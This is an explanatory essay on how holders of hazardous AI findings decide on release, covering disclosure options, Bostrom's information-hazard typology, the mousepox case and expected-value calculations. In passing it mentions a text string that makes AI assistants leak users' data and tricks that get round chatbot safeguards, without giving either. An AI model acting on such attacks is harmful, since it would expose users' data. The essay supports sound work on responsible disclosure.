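# Formal decision frameworks for whether to release a hazardous AI finding

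## What is being decided when someone holds a hazardous AI finding?

A hazardous AI finding is a true result, produced by or about an AI system, whose spread could enable serious harm. For example, an AI model may discover a flaw in software that hospitals run, or researchers may measure how much a chatbot helps a novice with dangerous biology. Whoever holds such a result has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. Attackers and defenders could both use the result, and both can read the same paper. Formal decision frameworks are methods for making this choice explicitly, by listing the possible harms and benefits, estimating how likely they are, and comparing the options by a stated rule.

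The idea of an information hazard predates the AI cases. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False alarms also do damage. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, point out that an unfounded estimate of how easily someone could break a cryptocurrency may itself undermine confidence in it. But a false alarm can be remedied with a correction, which is not possible when the finding is true.

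### Three kinds of finding

The most common findings are weaknesses that a model discovers in something people rely on. The AI developer Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects. Each report describes a flaw that the maintainer can fix and that an attacker can exploit until the fix reaches users. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed weaknesses in widely used cryptography. These are the same kind of finding, but fixing them requires changing standards across the internet.

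A measured dangerous capability is different because there may be nothing to patch. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, found that language models can bring people with little training in the life sciences up to expert level or beyond. The paper acknowledges that this result could draw attention to a route to harm. It defends publication on the ground that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards and access controls. The law can also narrow the choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons development may inadvertently breach national security law or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test harmless stand-in tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals, which provide weaker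 evidence.

The third kind is a method that makes AI systems more capable or easier to misuse. Evaluators often need special techniques to bring out a model's capabilities, and other people can use those techniques for their own purposes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest among developers and countries, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Because the finding is itself a set of instructions, it is hard to publish a useful version that attackers could not also follow.

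### The options between silence and full publication

"Release" covers any disclosure of a finding, from a private report to affected parties to full publication. The holder has at least six intermediate options, and can combine them or move from one to the next.

The established practice in computer security is to report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, usually with a deadline after which the discoverer goes public, which puts pressure on slow vendors. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It generally withholds the full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users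 have time to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) also introduced a policy for flaws the company finds in other people's software.

All this assumes there is someone to tell. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research organisations, gives the example of a technique for making realistic fake video. The technique exploits a weakness in human vision, so there is no vendor to notify. The holder could tell researchers who work on detection, but would have to decide who counts as one, and might be unable to find the right people without revealing that the technique exists.

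Defender-first release gives selected defenders the finding, or the system that produces such findings, some time before everyone else. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the best-known AI case, in which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. The essay calls this in many respects the kind of disclosure that security researchers had long asked for. The approach puts defenders who are not selected at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators privately pressed for wider sharing because the arrangement excluded most financial supervisors.

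An author who redacts a paper limits its content rather than its audience. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a 2026 study of how outsiders can manipulate AI search engines, publishes its measurements but withholds the templates for generating manipulative content. The study argues that manipulators can already buy the know-how, whereas defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first. This is a claim about marginal harm, the harm that release adds to what would have happened without it, and it is only as strong as the evidence that such services are on sale. Redaction also requires the author to guess correctly which parts are dangerous. In one of the failures that Partnership on AI imagines, a student reconstructs a whole system from the parts its makers thought safe to publish.

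Some findings lose their scientific use when the author cuts the sensitive part, because nobody can then check them. One answer is to give vetted readers access to that part. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered system for a paper on AI and biological security, in which a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, helps control access to data and methods. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar split for models of how AI could cause harm, with broad insights shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters going to trusted technical bodies. Someone has to vet the readers carefully enough to prevent leaks.

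A holder who delays publication may fix a date in advance, wait for an event such as a finished defence or a rival about to publish, or release weaker versions first and watch how people use them. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, draws a lesson from a 2019 exercise in which participants played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Other laboratories may be close behind, so refusing to publish may delay the finding's appearance by only months or a few years. The panel should therefore ask what defenders could do in that time. If they could do nothing, there is little point in waiting.

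Researchers who delay also risk losing credit for the discovery. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash does not disclose the document's contents, but anyone can use it later to check that the document has not changed. Anthropic now publishes hashes for software flaws. Its public ledger held 7,349 of them in early November 2026, including some for flaws it had not yet reported to anyone.

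### Announcing only that the result exists

The remaining option is to announce that a result exists, perhaps with proof, and keep its contents secret. It looks the safest of the six but is the easiest to misjudge. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a trial of a modest version. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor, the product and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. The aim is to alert companies further down the supply chain, which will have to pass the fix on to their own users. Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial.

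Google tried a much bolder version in March 2026. Its researchers had worked out how a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about one-twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. People rather than an AI system made this finding, but the release problem was the same. Babbush and Neven explain that Google published the hardware estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a solution exists while keeping it secret. This would show defenders how urgent the problem was without giving attackers instructions.

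The secret lasted two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the group's earlier papers, combined their ideas and published a design that needs similar resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who had found the original improvement, says he now thinks the group should have just published it. He argues that a conspicuous secret attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be most of what they need to find it. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to coerce.

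This was a weak secret from the start, since Gidney knew that a paper from four months earlier had given away the key technique, so the speed with which it came out may not generalise. His argument about existence does, though. Bostrom had made it fifteen years earlier, noting that merely showing a nuclear bomb is possible helps the next country build one. Project Zero's notices give away far less because, as Willis says, everyone already expects complex software to have flaws. The harm from an announcement therefore depends on how surprising it is that the result exists at all. Vagueness also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets.

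### Why the two mistakes are not alike

Publication cannot be undone, because an author cannot recall every copy of a paper or piece of code or make readers forget it. Someone who withholds a finding can usually still publish it later. In the Mythos programme, for example, partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Anthropic later adapted the terms so that partners could share key information more widely. Once partners had shared that information, Anthropic could not have made it confidential again.

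The intermediate options are also irreversible. A holder can go from a private report to a redacted paper to full publication, but cannot take back a report or an announcement once it is made.

"Usually" is needed because a rival may publish the finding or an employee may leak it, and then the holder no longer has a choice to make. A late release also cannot undo harm that an early one would have prevented, such as an attack on a hospital the month before. Holders can also have bad reasons for secrecy. Partnership on AI warns of companies that protect their intellectual property in the name of responsibility, and participants in the risk-modelling workshop observed that fear of liability gives firms strong reasons to suppress what they know. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to start with a narrow release and set a date to reconsider, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*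 (Navaie, 2026) proposes for every restriction, but it does not by itself justify permanent silence.

### What formal tools could add, and how to judge them

Experienced people disagree about these choices. After the 2019 exercise, Leibowicz and colleagues conducted an admittedly unscientific poll of 20 AI researchers. One sizeable group thought openness was right in almost all cases, another wanted review before publication, and another preferred sharing within trusted groups. Formal tools could help with different parts of this disagreement.

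A typology classifies the ways true information can do harm, which helps the holder notice dangers that are easy to overlook. A value-of-information analysis estimates how much the holder would gain, on average, by learning more before choosing. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, checking and combining experts' probability judgments, and it supplies estimates when there are too few past cases to base them on.

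These tools could improve judgment in three senses that people often confuse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Judgments may become more consistent, so that two reviewers who see the same case reach the same answer. They may become more accurate, so that reviewers' beliefs about the case are closer to the truth. For probabilities, accuracy includes calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Finally, decisions may lead to better outcomes, with less harm done and more people protected.

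Navaie proposes a code of research norms that includes a disclosure ladder and a scoring rubric. He reports that raters who applied the rubric to eight alignment papers reached a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so the raters interpreted the rubric in much the same way. However, raters could agree this closely and still all reach the same wrong conclusion, and kappa does not measure whether using the rubric makes anyone safer. Navaie presents the result only as a sign that the instrument is workable.

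Anthropic's figures on software flaws show high accuracy but few known patches. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the models' candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% as real. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent and patches take time, so the share should rise. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and the dashboard does not count those users.

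Outcomes are the hardest of the three to observe, because we can see only what follows the option the holder chose. If the holder withholds a finding and no attack follows, nobody can tell from that case alone whether withholding it prevented an attack or no one was going to attempt one.

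## What do typologies of information hazards tell a decision-maker?

People who hold a hazardous finding seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so they have to think through the possible harms before they decide. Bostrom wrote his 2011 paper to help with this. He classifies information hazards both by the form in which the information travels and by the kind of harm it does.

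### How the information travels

A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An AI example would be working code that a model wrote to exploit a flaw in hospital software.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed instructions, because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. For example, if a laboratory reports that a little extra training removes a chatbot's safeguards, a competent reader can reproduce the result without the training code.

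An attention hazard can come from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among many possible methods, and a paper that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom adds that when defenders focus better on their greatest weaknesses, their conclusions may be more useful to an adversary. The 2026 study of novices and biology ran this risk, even though anyone could already use a language model. In one historical case, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

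Bostrom's other three modes matter less often to a release decision. A template hazard arises when people can copy a whole way of working, as they might from the full log of an AI agent breaking into a test network. A signalling hazard arises when a message reveals something about its sender. For example, a company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking also reveals how strong its models are. An evocation hazard arises from how information is presented. A video of a chatbot coaching a would-be poisoner may stir impulses that a table of success rates would not.

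The mode affects which release options can work. Redacting the right details from a paper can deal with a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. Google's zero-knowledge proof, for example, hid the design of its quantum attack but revealed that an attack needs far less hardware than people had thought. Announcing that a paper has a secret part may also create an attention hazard, since an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable.

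If a finding poses an attention hazard, its holder can release it quietly, with a dull title and no press release. Lewis and colleagues list similar measures, such as not highlighting the possible misuse and writing in jargon that professionals understand. They warn that this obscurity has drawbacks and may not last as the scientific literature becomes more accessible.

Sometimes the rules forbid the option that the typology recommends. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 US directive allows fundamental research to be only open or classified. Redaction is therefore unavailable unless the government invokes export controls, and journals have almost always published hazardous virus papers in full.

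### What kind of harm it does

Bostrom's second list has six groups. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

| Group | How the harm arises | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy or competitor grows stronger, or the holder becomes a target | Criminals exploit a flaw that an AI bug finder published before the patch |
| Social organisation and markets | Information upsets shared expectations, or one side of a deal knows more than the other | A true result about broken encryption starts a run on a cryptocurrency |
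| Irrationality and error | Information misleads or distracts people, or hides something more important | Thousands of minor AI-found flaws bury a serious one in a maintainer's inbox |
| Valuable states and activities | Knowing something makes people's lives worse | Rarely decisive for release |
| Information technology systems | An input disrupts a system, or a working system serves a harmful purpose | A published string of text makes AI assistants leak their users' data |
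| Development | Progress in a field brings dangerous capabilities, whoever the current rivals are | A new training method makes every laboratory's models better at hacking |

Some subtypes cover harms that a holder who thinks only about attackers would miss. In what Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard, having information makes someone a target. The coercion Gidney warns about is an example.

Another type of hazard is information asymmetry, which matters for private reports and defender-first release. Suppose an AI developer privately tells some firms about serious flaws in their systems. Those firms have a reason to buy more insurance against hacking, but the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. The insurer raises everyone's premiums, the safer firms drop their coverage, and in the extreme case the insurance market collapses. Bostrom notes that providing more information may be the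 best response to this kind of hazard.

Norm hazards can also favor openness. Bostrom suggests that the strongest case for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may be that convenient exceptions would weaken fragile norms of truthful reporting. When a company suppresses a result, even for good reasons, it becomes easier for other companies to suppress results without good reasons.

### How much the finding adds, and for whom

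Bostrom's categories help a decision-maker notice a harm but not judge its size. Lewis and colleagues, who work on biological security, offer several principles for judging size. The first is to assess marginal harm by comparing the finding with what is already widely available. A finding is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to someone's capacity to do harm.

They then treat misuse as a puzzle that may need several pieces. A piece is less dangerous when many others are still unknown, and the most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to find. That piece may be a broadly useful technique, or a skill that specialists learn through practice and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. Information is also more hazardous when it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment.

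The danger of releasing information can change over time. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who wrote a rival typology for people working on biological risk, give the example of the smallpox genome. It was not particularly dangerous when it was published online, but became more so once DNA synthesis was cheap. AI may be causing a similar change. In 2018 Lewis and colleagues described unwritten laboratory know-how as a possibly important barrier to misuse. Language models probably weaken that barrier, although the 2026 study of novices tested computer work rather than laboratory work.

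The last test is who could use the finding. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, defenders can share an easily discovered weakness widely, because those attackers probably know it or will soon find it. Publishing the same weakness is risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it on their own. For example, an intelligence agency would quickly discover a simple trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards, but most petty fraudsters would not.

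Crawford and colleagues consider careless people as well as malicious ones. In 1997, after the New Zealand government refused to approve a rabbit disease for pest control, farmers are believed to have smuggled it in and released it. They meant no harm to people, and reviewers who considered only terrorists would have missed them.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that whoever holds a finding should release it in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. This rule is harder to apply when each option could worsen a different threat. For example, publishing research on H5N1 bird flu could help a malicious actor, but keeping it secret could hinder surveillance of the natural virus.

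### A quick screen

Few findings deserve this much analysis. Individual researchers can use a simpler screen that considers potency and counterfactual rarity. Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how severely and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is high when few people already have the information or would soon get it anyway. It depends on how much specialist knowledge the discovery takes, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives are to look for it.

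If potency is low, the researcher can stop there. If the information is potent but common, restricting it achieves little, and effort should go into making it harder to act on. For instance, everyone knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so governments control uranium instead. Only information that is both potent and rare calls for a closer look at whether to develop it, whom to tell and what to leave out, and the screen does not settle those questions.

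It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's attention hazard. A fact that thousands of specialists could look up counts as common, yet a prominent paper can still alert someone who would never have looked. One way to reconcile them is to count the likely attackers who have noticed what the fact is useful for, instead of the people who have access to it.

### The mousepox paper

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls a 2001 mousepox experiment the most widely cited example of the dual-use potential of life-science research. Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to develop an infectious contraceptive for pest mice in Australia. The virus they altered unexpectedly killed mice, including vaccinated and naturally resistant ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone could use the same approach to make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

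According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers warned two review committees before the experiment that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, and Jackson says neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. After getting the result, they consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress it. The Australian government also had no objection, because the work did not violate the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. But the treaty bans making weapons, so a paper can comply with it and still help someone make one.

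Lewis and colleagues report arguments for and against publication. The Australian government's main reason for publishing was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without suspecting the danger. Some experts thought the paper helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Critics replied that information about how to manipulate a virus that kills 30% of the people it infects could only endanger society.

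Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and the experiment should never have happened. If the result was predictable, withholding the paper would have kept little information from other virologists, though it might have kept a good deal from people who do not read virology papers.

The categories help to separate these arguments. As a data hazard, the paper may have added little, since Jackson counts four earlier papers on similar changes to a related virus. As an idea hazard, the most capable attackers learned nothing new from it if Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet bioweapons programme, was right that genetic engineering could overcome any vaccine. It may have mattered more as an attention hazard. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* while discussing something else, and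 the magazine ran a story to coincide with publication. The coverage was enormous and revived after the anthrax letters that October. On this reading, the researchers could have reduced the hazard more by avoiding the press than by cutting the methods.

Lewis and colleagues weigh the case differently. They think the mousepox result supplies much more of the knowledge needed to cause harm than the disputed discovery of a new botulinum toxin, and that its worst outcome would threaten civilisation. Disclosing it may therefore require stronger reasons, though they do not say whether the reasons were strong enough. The disagreement is about how much the earlier papers had already revealed. Those papers had shown that such changes make a virus deadlier, but the death of vaccinated and resistant mice was still a surprise.

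Publicity had the same role when researchers assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) observes that the published methods led to media coverage spelling out the implications. That coverage drew attention to the data the scientists had supplied.

### What the categories leave open

A finding can belong to several categories at once. Google's announcement created an idea hazard, an attention hazard and a knowing-too-much hazard, and perhaps a norm hazard if it shook confidence in a currency. The number of categories does not show how dangerous a finding is, because one category may account for nearly all of the danger. Bostrom does not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to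 proceed as though there were no hazard.

A long list of harms may still push its users towards secrecy. Bostrom names more than thirty hazards but gives no matching list of benefits. Crawford and colleagues try to correct this by giving half their typology to the risks of secrecy, such as dangerous work that continues because outsiders don't know about it. They also object that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion without argument, since the reasons for silence might themselves be hazardous to state.

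The principles of Lewis and colleagues show which features make a finding more dangerous, but not how to weigh them against each other. To decide whether to worry more about a difficult technique that only states could use or an easy trick that would suit thousands of criminals, a holder needs estimates of probability and harm.

No study appears to have tested whether a typology improves, or even changes, how people judge hazardous findings. The nearest evidence comes from biology journals that screened submissions for possible misuse. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason.

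These numbers are strikingly low, since the US government was then spending billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on the type of research most likely to raise concern. Rappert attributes them partly to how institutions identify and describe the risks. But the numbers may be low because dangerous papers are rare. To find out, someone would have to give reviewers papers that independent experts had already assessed, then compare the verdicts of reviewers who used a typology with those of reviewers who did not.

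## How is the expected value of release calculated?

Expected value combines a holder's estimates of probability and harm. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a coin toss that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails has an expected value of $2.50.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, applies this idea to scientific work that people could use for good or for harm. His procedure has five steps:

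1. List the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Combine them into possible states of the world, such as "a vaccine and no attack".
3. Give each state a value and a probability.
4. Multiply and add to get the expected value of each option.
5. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

### A worked example

Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to investigate if a flu virus could start spreading through the air between people. The knowledge has a 0.5 probability of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 0.05 probability of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. He assumes that nothing else matters, that each event can happen only once, and that nobody else will make the discovery. If the scientist abandons the project, neither event happens and the expected value is zero.

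| State of the world | Value in lives | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | −2,500 |

Going ahead with the project has an expected value of minus 2,500 lives, so under this procedure the scientist should abandon it. There is only a 5% chance that an attack would follow, but it would kill so many people that the expected deaths outweigh the expected lives saved by a vaccine, even though a vaccine is much more likely.

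A shorter calculation gives the same answer because the lives saved and lost add up. On average, the vaccine saves 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives and the attack kills 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 people. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected value of going ahead is 2,500 − 100,000*p* lives, which is zero at the break-even probability of 2.5%.

Near the break-even point, a small error in the estimated probability of an attack reverses the advice. At 2% the project saves 500 lives on average, and at 3% it loses 500. There are far too few past attacks to determine which estimate is right. The break-even point also depends on the other estimates. It rises to 5% if the vaccine would save 10,000 lives, and falls to 0.25% if the attack would kill a million people.

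The calculation is more useful when the estimates are far from break-even. An adviser who estimates a 10% to 30% chance of an attack can recommend against the project without narrowing the range.

Douglas's example is about doing the research, but the same calculation applies to publishing it. The probabilities are then those of each outcome if the scientist publishes a result she already has. An accident during the original experiment is no longer a reason to hold back, although accidents in laboratories that repeat the work still count. Holding back also no longer guarantees an expected value of zero, because an existing result can leak.

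### What would have happened anyway

Other people can often make the same discovery. Douglas points out that the scientist is then replacing one gamble with another and has to compare the two. Only the marginal harms and benefits of release count, meaning those that release adds.

Suppose another laboratory may publish the same result. Even if the scientist keeps hers secret, there is now a 4% chance of an attack and a 10% chance of a vaccine. Withholding has an expected value of 500 − 4,000 = −3,500 lives. Publishing still has an expected value of −2,500, so it is now better by 1,000 lives.

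However, a rival's paper would help vaccine developers too. If the chance of a vaccine without her paper is 40% rather than 10%, publishing would save only 500 expected lives and still cause 1,000 expected deaths, so she should withhold it after all. Holders who argue that a finding will come out anyway must apply the argument to its benefits as well as its harms. Whether to publish depends heavily on how likely independent discovery is.

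In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) works through a fuller example with invented figures. The US National Institutes of Health commissioned his analysis for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research. The question was whether to fund experiments expected to make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In Selgelid's example, bird flu has a 10% chance, without the research, of naturally evolving into a pandemic that kills 100 million people, which is 10 million expected deaths. With the research, there is a 50% chance of having control measures that would cut the toll to 40 million, so expected deaths from a natural pandemic fall to 7 million. But the research also has a 1.1% chance of causing a pandemic through an accident or misuse, and the worst version kills 2.5 billion people. This adds 2.66 million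 expected deaths, for a total of 9.66 million.

The research would save a net 340,000 lives in expectation, but the margin is narrow. If the chance of a research-caused pandemic were 1.25% instead of 1.1%, with the same mix of severities, the recommendation would reverse.

The example also shows why Douglas includes the second step. The new control measures would save lives in some of the pandemics that the research causes, so the analyst has to consider benefits and harms together rather than adding them up separately.

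### More than two options

The holder of a hazardous finding who considers only full publication and silence may miss a better choice. The table below adds a hypothetical option, reporting the finding privately, to Douglas's original example.

| Option | Chance of vaccine | Chance of attack | Expected value in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report privately to vaccine developers | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 |
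| Publish in full | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2,500 − 5,000 = −2,500 |

The private report is the best of the three. Publishing in full instead would, on average, save another 500 lives but cause another 4,000 deaths. Advocates of full publication therefore cannot claim the whole value of the vaccine as a benefit, because the safer private report would provide most of it. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, similarly argues that a different experiment can promote the same values as a dangerous one.

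A middle option also makes it easier to be cautious without contradiction. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid 2013), the psychologist Michael Smithson examines the choice between leaving research alone and banning it. Suppose a ban would prevent all misuse, and someone would leave the research alone only if the odds against misuse were at least 10 to 1. If unrestricted research is worth 1 when nobody misuses it and 0 when somebody does, this person must value the ban at about 0.91, which means believing that it sacrifices very little.

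People who think bans have significant downsides cannot consistently hold such a strict threshold. Adding regulation as a third option removes the inconsistency. In one of Smithson's examples, the decision-maker leaves research alone when the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, regulates it when they are between 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and bans it when they are lower. These thresholds are consistent with valuing a ban at only 0.69.

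### Testing Douglas's amendments

Douglas discusses six criticisms of his procedure. He asks how much he would have to change if they were right, but does not judge whether they are.

One criticism is that no single scale captures everything that matters. Counting lives, for example, leaves out illness. Quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length of life with health, include illness but leave out the privacy people lose to new security measures. A total also doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the same people who bear the risks. Douglas would use the best available scale and treat the result as an imperfect indicator that the decision-maker can override for reasons the scale omits.

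This works if the decision-maker is disciplined. Someone who can override any unwelcome result is not really using the procedure. A reasonable safeguard would be to list the missing considerations before calculating the expected value, and then ask whether they are important enough to outweigh the result. In the original example, those considerations would have to justify an expected loss of 2,500 lives.

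Douglas responds similarly to the criticism that the probabilities and values are uncertain. He would calculate with the best estimates but allow a preference for options whose consequences are better understood. This is sensible when one option has a much higher expected value than the others. But when the probability of an attack is plausibly anywhere from 1% to 5%, and the break-even point falls within that range, the best estimate gives an answer that the evidence does not support. Selgelid calls the method impractical for policy on gain-of-function research because nobody can list all the possible outcomes or predict malicious use with any confidence.

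Reviewers who list three ways to misuse a finding will probably also underestimate the chance of a fourth that nobody has thought of. Smithson describes a classic study in which people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might not start. They gave a cause a higher probability when it was listed separately than when it was part of a catch-all category. Calling the expected value an imperfect indicator does not correct this underestimate.

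The estimates may also be biased. Douglas replies that intuitive decisions are at least as vulnerable, and that writing the numbers down may expose the bias. The philosopher Steve Clarke, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's collection, gives an example that supports this reply. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. An estimated 350 more people died on the roads by the end of the year, which exceeds the 266 passengers and crew killed on the hijacked planes. Travellers who had compared the risks of driving and flying might have avoided the mistake.

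Douglas's other suggestion, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, is less convincing because it helps only if people are known to underestimate those outcomes. He also lists opposite biases, such as exaggerating the probability of extreme events. Doubling the weight of an attack would lower the break-even probability from 2.5% to 1.25%, which would make the scientist's error worse if she had already exaggerated the danger.

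The procedure also takes time and expertise. Douglas suggests that scientists follow a simple rule, such as ignoring misuse unless there is a clear and present risk, and leave the hard cases to a committee. He distinguishes the standard for a right decision, which may still be the highest expected value, from the method people use to reach it.

A simple rule works well for routine work, but it also has to catch the dangerous cases. The mousepox experiment would probably have passed such a rule beforehand, since the researchers thought a lethal virus was unlikely, but would have failed it once they had the result. A sensible rule would therefore require a second check before publication. Someone would also need to calculate the expected value of release for a sample of cases to test whether the rule works.

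The remaining criticism about outcomes concerns attitudes to risk. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and an independent 50% chance of producing a harm worth −100. Publishing and withholding both have an expected value of zero, but publishing has a 25% chance of leaving the world 100 worse off. Many people would think it right to withhold the paper.

Selgelid gives a starker example: a die roll that costs you $100,000 if it lands on six and pays you $20,001 otherwise. Its expected value is 83 cents, yet almost everyone without a fortune would refuse to play.

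Douglas would start from neutrality about risk and add a penalty for risky options if someone gives a sound argument for one. This starting point matters because it puts the burden of proof on those who favor caution. Selgelid argues that in a democracy, policy should reflect how much risk the public is willing to take. The public's attitude to risk seems a better basis for the penalty than a scientist's own.

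Simpler cautious rules also have problems. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. It gives no guidance when the same attack could happen whether or not the scientist publishes. Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid any action that might cause serious harm, which, as Clarke explains, can rule out every option. For example, publishing a virus paper might help an attacker, but withholding it might leave people without a vaccine.

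### Responsibility and freedom of inquiry

Douglas's last criticism is that expected value ignores how a person contributes to an outcome. A scientist who publishes a cancer treatment intends to cure patients and merely foresees that someone might turn the work into a weapon. The attack would also be another person's crime. On some moral theories, she should therefore give the harm less weight than the benefit.

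Other philosophers in the collection give reasons to resist this discount. Suzanne Uniacke argues that people are accountable for someone else's wrongdoing if they can foresee it and provide the means or opportunity, as when a bartender serves a customer who is likely to drive home drunk. Publishing a dangerous method fits this description, and on her account it creates a special duty to try to prevent misuse. Seumas Miller defends a principle against foreseeably giving malicious people the means to do great harm, though he allows exceptions.

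Douglas suggests adding a weight for responsibility to the calculation, which makes the disagreement more precise. In his flu example, the scientist should go ahead only if she gives each death from an attack less than half the weight of each life saved by the vaccine. Few people would defend such a large discount if they had to explain it to the victims' families. But a weight cannot represent an absolute prohibition. If helping a murderer is always wrong, no number of lives saved could justify it, and the decision-maker should rule the option out before doing the calculation.

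Appeals to freedom of inquiry need similar care. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, separates two claims that scientists often make together: that governments should leave scientists free to choose their work, and that scientists may ignore how people are likely to use it.

The first claim can be a good argument against state censorship, but it doesn't help a scientist who is already free to publish decide whether she should. Douglas responds to the second by pointing out that we expect arms manufacturers to consider the likely uses of what they sell. We expect the same of companies whose cleaning products can be ingredients in illegal drugs. Knowledge is also a tool, so its producers need a special reason to be exempt. If knowledge is valuable for its own sake, that value counts as a benefit of release, but it may still be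 too small to outweigh the harm.

Who makes the decision matters as well as the expected value. Selgelid argues that a government needs stronger grounds to censor a study than to refuse to fund it, because censorship interferes directly with free speech and academic freedom.

### When cost-benefit reasoning excuses censorship

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments may sometimes have to suppress dangerous research, but they worry about officials who treat a negative expected value as enough reason to suppress it. Authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by claiming that the speech they suppress is dangerous.

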